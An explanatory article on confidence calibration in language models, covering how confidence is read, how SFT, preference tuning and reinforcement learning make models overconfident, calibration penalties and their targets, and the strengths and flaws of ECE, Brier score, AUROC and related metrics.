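# Calibration penalties in language-model training, compared with preference tuning alone

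## Confidence and the stages of training

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can measure the model's confidence in an answer from those probabilities or by asking it to state a figure, such as "90% sure". A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to leave it too confident. Researchers have tried to correct this with calibration penalties, which are extra terms in the training objective that grow with overconfidence or miscalibration.

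A model's stated confidence can help a user decide whether to check its answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. If the model had given 3 July with 95% confidence, a user who trusted that figure would copy the date into a form without checking it. At 40%, the same user would look the date up and lose only a minute.

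Kalai and colleagues propose a marking rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that acts on its confidence would risk that loss when it is 95% confident, but would decline to answer when it is 40% confident.

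A calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, so a single such error does not prove that a model is miscalibrated. Miscalibration can be detected only over many answers, for example when one in five or one in three of the answers given with 95% confidence is wrong.

### Three readings of confidence

Answer probability comes straight from the model's output distribution. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to read. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, listed the options by letter and read off the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability always leaks to tokens that are not options, so Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, divide by the total for the four letters:

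confidence in A = π(A|x) / [π(A|x) + π(B|x) + π(C|x) + π(D|x)]

Here x is the question and π(A|x) is the probability the model assigns to the letter A after reading it.

Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 replies to each question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the measure of confidence. Another method needs less compute. It scores one string by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't get low scores just because of their length.

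Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a confidence measure called P(True). The model first answers the question. A new prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, with the two choices given as lettered options. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "true", so it depends on a single token however long the answer is. P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but calibration became much better with twenty.

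Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Phrases come from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", which the researcher converts to numbers. Stated confidence is often the only measure of the model's confidence that an ordinary user can see. The model generates it like any other text, and no mechanism forces it to agree with the answer probability. Sometimes the model doesn't give a usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that under one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a usable figure in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test.

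The readings can disagree widely. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the stated confidence of five small assistant models was 25 to 60 percentage points above their answer probability and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On easier tests, the two readings were about equally well calibrated, and neither was consistently better. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence was about as well calibrated as answer probability in English but clearly worse in African languages. The readings can also disagree before assistant training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) applied all three to the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 for answer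 probability, 0.04 for P(True) and 0.52 for a stated percentage.

Even a single reading of a model's confidence can change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question sets, mean answer probability was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the question alone, and overconfident in all 20 with the fuller prompt. A calibration penalty acts on one reading under one prompt, so any gain must also be shown on other readings and prompts before anyone can call the model better calibrated in general.

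### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text. Olmo 3, an open model family that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines stage by stage, was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Take a large set of two-option questions that the model cannot tell apart in difficulty, and suppose its preferred option is right on 60% of them. If it gives that option probability p, its average loss is

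−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

If a model assigns probability p to an outcome that occurs 60% of the time, its expected log loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The loss is 1.23 at p = 0.95 and 0.70 at p = 0.7, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.6. Overconfidence raises the loss, so training that lowers the loss moves confidence back towards the true rate.

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument about calibration for whole texts. They multiply the probability of every text that the model rates above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals, apart from its sign, the gap between the probability the model gives those texts and their frequency in the data. If the gap is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument covers calibration at only one threshold,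 which is weaker than calibration at every level of confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of the kind "wherever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss on them. They assume that training finds all such improvements, which is plausible when the adjustment is easy to learn. Their experiments support this assumption. In more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Calibration was poor on mathematics when the models reasoned step by step before answering. This is expected under the theory, because a model can hardly adjust the probability of its final answer from the first token if it cannot yet predict that answer.

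Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but trains the model on example answers of the kind its developers want, about 2.3 million of them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. This stage can end in overconfidence even though the loss is still proper, because the 60% in the example above exists only across many questions. Any one training question has one label, and the loss on that question, −log p, keeps falling until p reaches 1. On a first pass, the model has not seen the label, so a confident wrong guess incurs a large loss. On later passes over a small set, a network with billions of parameters can memorize the labels. Its probabilities on the training answers then approach 1, and it also gives extreme probabilities on new questions, where its accuracy has not risen to match.

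Developers have sometimes knowingly accepted the risk of overconfidence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, with 16 passes over examples from about 13,000 prompts. Loss on held-out data stopped improving after the first pass, but OpenAI kept training because human raters preferred the results. Growing overconfidence would worsen held-out loss, but so could changes in which tokens the model favours. More recent recipes use more data and fewer passes. *WildTrace* (2026), for example, retrains Olmo 3 with two passes.

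### Preference tuning

Preference tuning replaces example answers with judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss for the reward model as

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

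where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ the one the rater rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The language model then trains to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x) )

In this objective, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. E denotes the average over prompts x and over answers y sampled from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over those sampled answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

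The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model splits 60 to 40 between two answers and the first has a reward higher by 1. With β = 1 the solution gives the first answer 80%; with β = 0.25 it gives 99%. Correctness enters only so far as raters preferred correct answers, and nothing in the formula ties the 99% to a rate of being right.

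Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the equation to express the reward through the two models, r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). When they put this into the reward model's loss, Z(x) cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

−E[ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ) ]

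The symbols mean the same as before, except that E is now an average over a fixed set of labelled pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

### Correctness-reward reinforcement learning

Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can train a model without preferences. Correctness-reward reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for any other. On the earlier questions, where the preferred option is right 60% of the time, a model that picks that option with probability p gets an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy training would have led to p = 0.6. A wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model is, and so does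 "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response under this all-or-nothing scoring. Their proof concerns benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward.

The stages do not always come in this order. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report puts SFT first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5 ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and that one branch of Olmo 3 went from pretraining straight to reinforcement learning. A released "preference-tuned" model may therefore also carry the effects of other stages, which makes it an imperfect baseline. Nakkiran and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or correctness-reward training, though their theory does not rule it out. In practice, these stages often make calibration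 worse.

### Adding a penalty

A calibration penalty puts back some of the pressure that those objectives lack and that memorised examples wear away. Its general form is

loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The penalty is computed from the model's confidence, and some designs compare that confidence with whether the model's answers are right. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0, only the cross-entropy loss of ordinary fine-tuning remains. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning use their own objectives in place of cross-entropy.

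Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on four-option questions and their answers, with no calibration penalty, brought accuracy to 90% but left the model poorly calibrated. Training on the penalty alone brought calibration error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. A model that gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated and useless, so reducing calibration error has little value unless the model stays accurate.

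A simpler alternative to a calibration penalty is to fine-tune on labelled answers without the penalty. Xiao and colleagues got similar results with and without it in a milder version of their training, which applied the loss only to the answer letter. Another alternative is temperature scaling, which divides a finished model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by one fitted number. This doesn't change the chosen answer and takes almost no compute. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model on three tests.

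An untreated preference-tuned model is therefore an easy baseline to beat. A harder test is whether a model trained with a calibration penalty is more reliable than one given the same fine-tuning without the penalty, or than the original model with its confidence rescaled.

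## Setting a target and measuring the miss

A calibration penalty compares the model's confidence with a target, the confidence it should have had. Nobody can observe this target for a single answer. If a model gives a correct answer with 80% confidence, its true chance of being right could have been 60% or 95%. Researchers therefore train towards a substitute. Some substitutes need no labels but ignore whether the answer was right. Others use correctness, but these are noisy and require checked answers.

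In the formulas below, p is the model's confidence in an answer, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the true chance that it is right.

### Targets for a penalty

The simplest target is a uniform distribution, which gives each of four options 25%. It needs no labels and has no sampling noise, because it is the same for every question. It is also wrong for any question the model can partly answer. A model that is right 70% of the time would become badly underconfident if training reached the target. The penalty is therefore useful only as a mild pull against the main loss. The penalty weight λ determines how far the model's confidence falls, and nothing in the target makes it stop at 70%.

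An earlier model's predictions carry more information because they differ from question to question. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which makes the earlier versions plausible targets. Using one as the target requires a copy of that model and a set of prompts, but no labels. On multiple-choice questions, the target also has no sampling noise, because the probability of each answer letter comes directly from the model.

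However, the earlier model's errors carry over. Its confidence matches its own accuracy, so if later training raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, the target is 15 points too low. A pretrained model also isn't calibrated on every task. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident when reasoning step by step on grade-school mathematics. The most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was often well under 100%.

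A target can also come from the accuracy of a group of similarly confident answers. The researcher collects, say, all answers given at 80% to 90% confidence and uses the fraction that are right as the target for the whole group. Every answer needs a label, and smaller groups give noisier targets. The standard error of an accuracy measured on n answers is √(q(1−q)/n), where q is the true accuracy. With q = 0.7, it is 0.05 for 100 answers and 0.23 for four. Splitting a training batch of 32 answers into eight groups leaves about four answers in each.

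Groups can also be formed by subject. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, did this so that their method would work without access to token probabilities. They clustered 12,000 trivia questions by meaning and used the language model's accuracy in each cluster as the target. They then trained a small separate model to predict that target from the question and the answer. Clusters could be as small as three questions, in which case the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.29 if the true rate is 0.5. Even so, training the small model on these targets gave better calibration overall than training it on whether each answer was right or wrong.

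The hit rate is the model's accuracy over repeated samples of one question. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write it as

hit rate = (1/N) · Σ yⱼ

where N is the number of sampled answers and yⱼ marks whether sample j is right. It requires a question with a checkable answer and N generations from the model, although some reinforcement learning methods already generate several answers per question. A hit rate of 0.5 from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.16, so the true rate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Bringing the standard error down to 0.05 takes 100 samples.

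The noisiest target is a single right-or-wrong outcome. It needs only one labelled answer per question, but when q is 0.5 its standard deviation is also 0.5, three times that of the ten-sample hit rate. It can still work if the penalty is a proper scoring rule. With squared error, the expected penalty is

E[(p − y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The noise appears only in the last term, which does not depend on p, so the penalty is lowest at p = q. Using a hit rate over N samples shrinks that term to q(1 − q)/N without moving the minimum. Noisy outcomes therefore make training less steady but do not change the target confidence. Absolute error lacks this property and would train the model to be overconfident. If q is 0.6, the expected value of |p − y| is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1.

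The choice between hit rate and single outcome also depends on when the model states its confidence. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in six samples out of ten and "Sydney" in the other four. Before it answers, 60% is the right confidence. After it has written "Sydney", a target of 60% trains it to be fairly confident in a wrong answer, whereas the single outcome gives a target of 0. Finlay and colleagues therefore use the hit rate for confidence stated before reasoning and the single outcome for confidence stated after answering. They also describe a weighted average of the two, which earlier work used when the model stated its confidence only once, after answering. All three targets can be used in a reinforcement-learning reward as well as in a penalty.

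### Scores for the finished model

After training, a researcher can score a model's calibration with only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each test answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most current benchmarks already supply both. They nonetheless found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

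Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most widely used score. In principle it is the average of |accuracy − p| over all the confidence levels the model uses. In practice few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual number of bins as 10 to 20, all of equal width.

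This version of ECE covers only the option the model chose. If a model gives its first choice 60% and its second 38%, the 38% never enters the score. Nixon and colleagues define a class-wise variant, static calibration error (SCE), that tests the probability of every option:

SCE = (1/K) · Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk/n) · |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

K is the number of options, n_bk is the number of questions on which option k's probability falls in bin b, and acc(b,k) is the share of those questions on which k is correct. On a lettered test, this measure can show whether a model assigns too much probability to option A.

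Equal-width bins have another drawback. Networks tend to be very confident, so one or two bins near 100% often hold most of the answers and largely determine ECE. The equal-count variant, adaptive calibration error (ACE), sets the boundaries so that each of R bins holds the same number of predictions:

ACE = (1/KR) · Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes other variants that square the gaps, average them and take the square root, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones.

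The choice of ECE variant can change a conclusion. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, Nixon and colleagues applied a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. ECE fell 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the class-wise version fell only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. The correction fits accuracy bin by bin, and ECE is also computed bin by bin, so ECE overstates the improvement. If ECE is the only test, it could also overstate the benefit of a penalty built from binned gaps.

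The Brier score and log loss avoid bins altogether:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) · Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, and lower is better for both. They differ most on confident errors. Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.02 to its squared error but increases its log loss from 4.6 to 6.9. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate an average log loss. They have less effect on the Brier score because it averages squared errors, which can't exceed 1.

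AUROC measures whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones:

AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½ · P(p₊ = p₋)

where p₊ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and p₋ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Only the order matters, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

The risk-coverage curve applies the same ranking to a decision. The model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t, and the researcher plots the error rate on the questions it answers against the share it answers:

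coverage(t) = (answers with p ≥ t) / n

risk(t) = (wrong answers with p ≥ t) / (answers with p ≥ t)

Some papers plot accuracy in place of risk and call the result an accuracy-rejection curve. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it does not test whether confidence figures match actual accuracy. Which measure is more useful depends on the deployment. A clinic with time to check one answer in five needs only a good ranking of the answers by confidence, but a patient who reads "90% sure" needs the number to be right.

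### Ten answers, scored three times

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table shows scores for those ten answers under three assignments of confidence. For ECE, each distinct confidence level has its own bin. The last column shows the error rate if the model answers only the seven questions it is most confident about, with ties broken at random.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Error rate at 70% coverage |
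|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 30% on average |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 30% on average |
| 0.6 on right answers, 0.5 on wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1 | 0% |

Lowering every confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error, but a user still cannot tell which three answers are wrong. Assigning 0.6 to the right answers and 0.5 to the wrong ones gives by far the worst ECE but the best score in every other column. The ECE is 0.43, the weighted average of a 0.4 gap for the seven right answers and a 0.5 gap for the three wrong ones.

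The Brier score reflects both properties because it is the sum of a calibration term and a term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, give the general form of this split, which holds for any proper scoring rule. For the Brier score it is

Brier score = E[(p − a)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

where a is the accuracy of the answers that share a given confidence. With 0.9 on every answer, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.21. With 0.7 throughout they are 0 and 0.21, and with 0.6 and 0.5 they are 0.19 and 0. Mapping 0.6 to nearly 1 and 0.5 to nearly 0 would bring that last score close to 0 without any retraining. No such mapping can help a model that gives 0.7 to everything, because it has nothing to separate.

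A calibration penalty can lower ECE by pulling all confidences toward the average accuracy, which may make the model less useful. A fall in ECE is convincing evidence of improvement only if the Brier score also falls and AUROC does not.

### Faults of binned calibration error

A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. One example is random guessing among four options with 25% confidence in each. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the same problem for stated confidence. The problem can also arise unintentionally. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, warns that when confidence scores collapse into a narrow range near the average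 accuracy, ECE may stay low even though the scores no longer help anyone decide which answers to accept. A better estimator of ECE can't fix this, because the fault lies in calibration itself.

The ECE estimate is flawed because it depends on the choice of bins. In the third row of the table, the confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 had separate bins. With three equal-width bins over the whole range, both fall in the middle bin, where the mean confidence is 0.57 and the accuracy is 0.7. ECE drops from 0.43 to 0.13, although no answer or confidence has changed. Opposite errors in the same bin can cancel completely. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that picks 25% or 75% at random for an event that happens half the time. Its true calibration error is 0.25, but a single bin gives 0. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data, fixed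 bins can understate calibration error but never overstate it.

With limited data, sampling noise pushes the ECE estimate up. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% confidence does not always get exactly seven right, and the average gap between its accuracy and 0.7 is about 0.11. With 100 answers, the average gap is still about 0.04. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Using more bins hides less error, but each bin then holds fewer answers and adds more noise. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), estimating binned ECE to within ε takes on the order of B/ε² answers, where B is the number of bins, so halving the error in the estimate takes four times as many answers. A difference of 0.01 between two models' ECEs on a few hundred questions may well be noise.

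ECE can also jump after a negligible change in the model. If a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer, both with confidence 0.5, its ECE is 0. If its confidence moves to 0.501 on the right answer and 0.499 on the wrong one, its exact ECE becomes 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses a similar example to show that ECE is discontinuous.

More data does not fully solve the estimation problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error for a model whose confidences cover some interval around a value c. For any estimator of squared ECE, there is some distribution of the data on which its average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 the bound is 0.125, and it does not shrink as the sample grows. This is because accuracy could in principle jump between confidences of 0.701, 0.702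 and 0.703, and a finite sample has too few answers at each value to reveal it. For realistic models, accuracy probably changes smoothly with confidence. If so, answers with similar confidences carry information about one another, which recent estimators use.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with smoothing. Their measure, SmoothECE, takes a weighted average of the difference y − p over nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight, then computes the calibration error from the smoothed differences. The result would normally depend on the chosen smoothing width. SmoothECE avoids that choice by searching for the width that equals the resulting error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. Its standard plot does not show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a second measure is needed.

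Chatterjee and Barber's own alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

If a model gives a run of answers at 90% confidence and only 70% are right, the difference y − p averages −0.2. The product for two neighbours then averages 0.04, the square of that average difference. For a calibrated model, the product averages 0. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if accuracy does not fluctuate wildly with confidence. The basic formula assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, but models that state confidence in round numbers produce many ties. Chatterjee and Barber provide an extended version that handles ties.

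Berta and colleagues measure how much a model would gain from recalibration. Their estimator, V-ECE, fits a correction to the confidences on four fifths of the test answers, then measures how much the correction lowers a suitable loss on the remaining fifth. It does this five times and averages the results. A poor correction lowers the estimate, so on average V-ECE does not exceed the true calibration error.

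The test used 176 two-class classifiers, with simulated labels so that the true calibration error was known. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same points overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE for the usual absolute gap. The classifiers were for tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so language models may behave differently. The result still suggests that equal-count bins on a large test set are a reasonable minimum, and that the newer estimators matter most when the claimed gain is small.

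### Open-ended answers and calibration over meanings

All these scores assume that each answer has one confidence and one mark. Multiple-choice questions easily meet that assumption because the options are fixed and the answer key lists which is right. In open-ended text, many replies may be acceptable and some are partly right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that there is then no single target sequence whose probability could serve as the confidence. Marking a long reply only "right" or "wrong" also discards detail.

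For short factual questions, grouping answers by meaning solves much of the problem. Suppose a model replies "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.1 and "Lyon" with 0.2. The first three replies mean the same thing, so the model's confidence in Paris is 0.8. If it is right on 80% of the questions where it has this confidence, it is calibrated over meanings at that level. Using only the probability of the most likely string, 0.4, would make it look badly underconfident.

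Calibration over tokens is a different property, which requires that tokens given a probability of 70% turn out to be the next token 70% of the time. Researchers had good evidence that pretrained models achieve this, but such models may still not be calibrated over meanings, which depend on whole replies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models had good calibration over meanings on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They used a second language model to extract and group the meanings of most of the factual answers, and scored the results with SmoothECE. Larger pretrained models were no better calibrated than small ones, whereas earlier studies of next-token probabilities on multiple-choice tests had found that calibration improved with size.

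Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answer in advance. They also tested this on grade-school mathematics, using pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style of reply, they trained a small set of added weights to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The closer these predictions were to the model's actual distribution, the better calibrated the model tended to be. The test doesn't use correct answers, so it could in principle show where a pretrained model is safe to use as a calibration target before anyone has labelled data. But the evidence is a correlation within one model family and one question set.

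The method takes 50 generations per question, and even then the measured confidence has a standard error of up to 0.07. It also works only where replies fall into clear groups. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a model that is certain of an answer and can give many facts that support it. Each reply mentions different facts, so few replies logically imply one another, and a strict grouping by meaning would make the model's uncertainty look very high.

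Wang and Holmes replace the right-or-wrong mark with a score for how similar two replies are. The model generates several replies, and the one with the highest average similarity to the model's own samples becomes its answer. That average, s, is the score the model should expect if its own distribution is accurate. The researcher then measures the answer's similarity to a reference reply. The calibration error is

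E |f(s) − s|

where f(s) is the average similarity to the reference among answers with expected similarity s. If a model's replies agree with one another at 0.8 but with the references at only 0.5, it is overconfident. When the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to ordinary ECE. The method still needs reference replies, and its result is only as good as the similarity score. A score that gives credit for shared wording would treat consistent phrasing as confidence in the content.

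Rewording also causes problems for short answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC do not account for the variability of natural language. When they are computed under a single prompt, these metrics cannot show the kind of shift between prompts that Kim and Kang measured.

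## What preference tuning does to confidence

Part of the overconfidence seen after preference tuning comes from the training objective, whose optimum can be far more one-sided than the raters' judgements. Measurements on released models show a large loss of calibration after post-training as a whole, but it is less clear how much of that loss preference tuning causes, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also contribute.

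### Why the optimum is sharper than the raters' judgements

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

Dividing π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by its total over all answers, Z, gives a probability distribution, π\*. The objective then becomes

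β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. This is the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues rearrange to obtain DPO.

With two answers, A and B, Z cancels:

log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

Preference tuning thus adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the log-odds the reference model started with.

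Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and the reference model gives each answer 50%. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the share of people preferring A is σ(r(A) − r(B)). A share of 70% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The optimum then depends on β:

| β | Probability of A after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

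At β = 1, the tuned model's probabilities match the split among raters, but only because the reference model gave both answers equal probability. If the reference model had given A 70%, the tuned model would give it 84% even at β = 1.

This sharpening makes sense for choosing an answer. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them, whereas one that gives A 70% of the time satisfies only 58%. The sharpening does harm when someone reads the probability as confidence. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%, and 55% of raters also prefer that answer. With β = 0.1, the tuned model gives it 92%, but accuracy on such questions is still 60% because tuning added no information about whether the answer is right. Reward models that give higher scores to confident wording can make the problem worse.

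DPO has the same optimum in theory, but only if the data show how divided the raters are. Let m be β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios to the reference model. DPO's loss applies the sigmoid function σ to m. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(m) − 0.3 ln σ(−m), which is lowest at m = 0.85, the same value as the reward difference above. If the data contain only one judgement for the pair, the loss is −ln σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows, from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.02 at m = 4. Repeated passes over such data can push the model beyond even the sharp optimum in the table.

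Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about unlimited gaps in *The Alignment Paradox*. They capped the gap during DPO on Mistral-7B, which reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. This supports the idea that the growing gap causes some of the overconfidence, at least when training runs for several passes.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a model that favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do:

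π(y⁺|x) / [π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x)] > P(people prefer y⁺ to y⁻)

In the example with β = 0.1, the left side is 99.98% and the right side is 70%. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies does the same with new pairs, and then with the letters A to D on a multiple-choice test, so it is confident in its answer even when that answer is wrong.

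Xiao and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from three multiple-choice sets. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.2% for Vicuna to 20.1% for a version of Mistral-7B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). On a separate set of school science questions, ECE was between 8.5% and 13.3%. They also tracked the Llama 3.1 version of Tülu, an openly documented assistant, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to DPO, and its ECE after DPO was 19.5%.

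These figures fit the collapse argument but don't establish it. The preference data consist of whole replies, and no experiment in the paper traces how training on them affects answer letters. SFT could produce the same pattern if the model memorised its training answers. Xiao and colleagues chose models that were poorly calibrated, and passed over the official Llama 3.1 assistant partly because its calibration was decent. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how common the problem is, though they do show how bad it can be.

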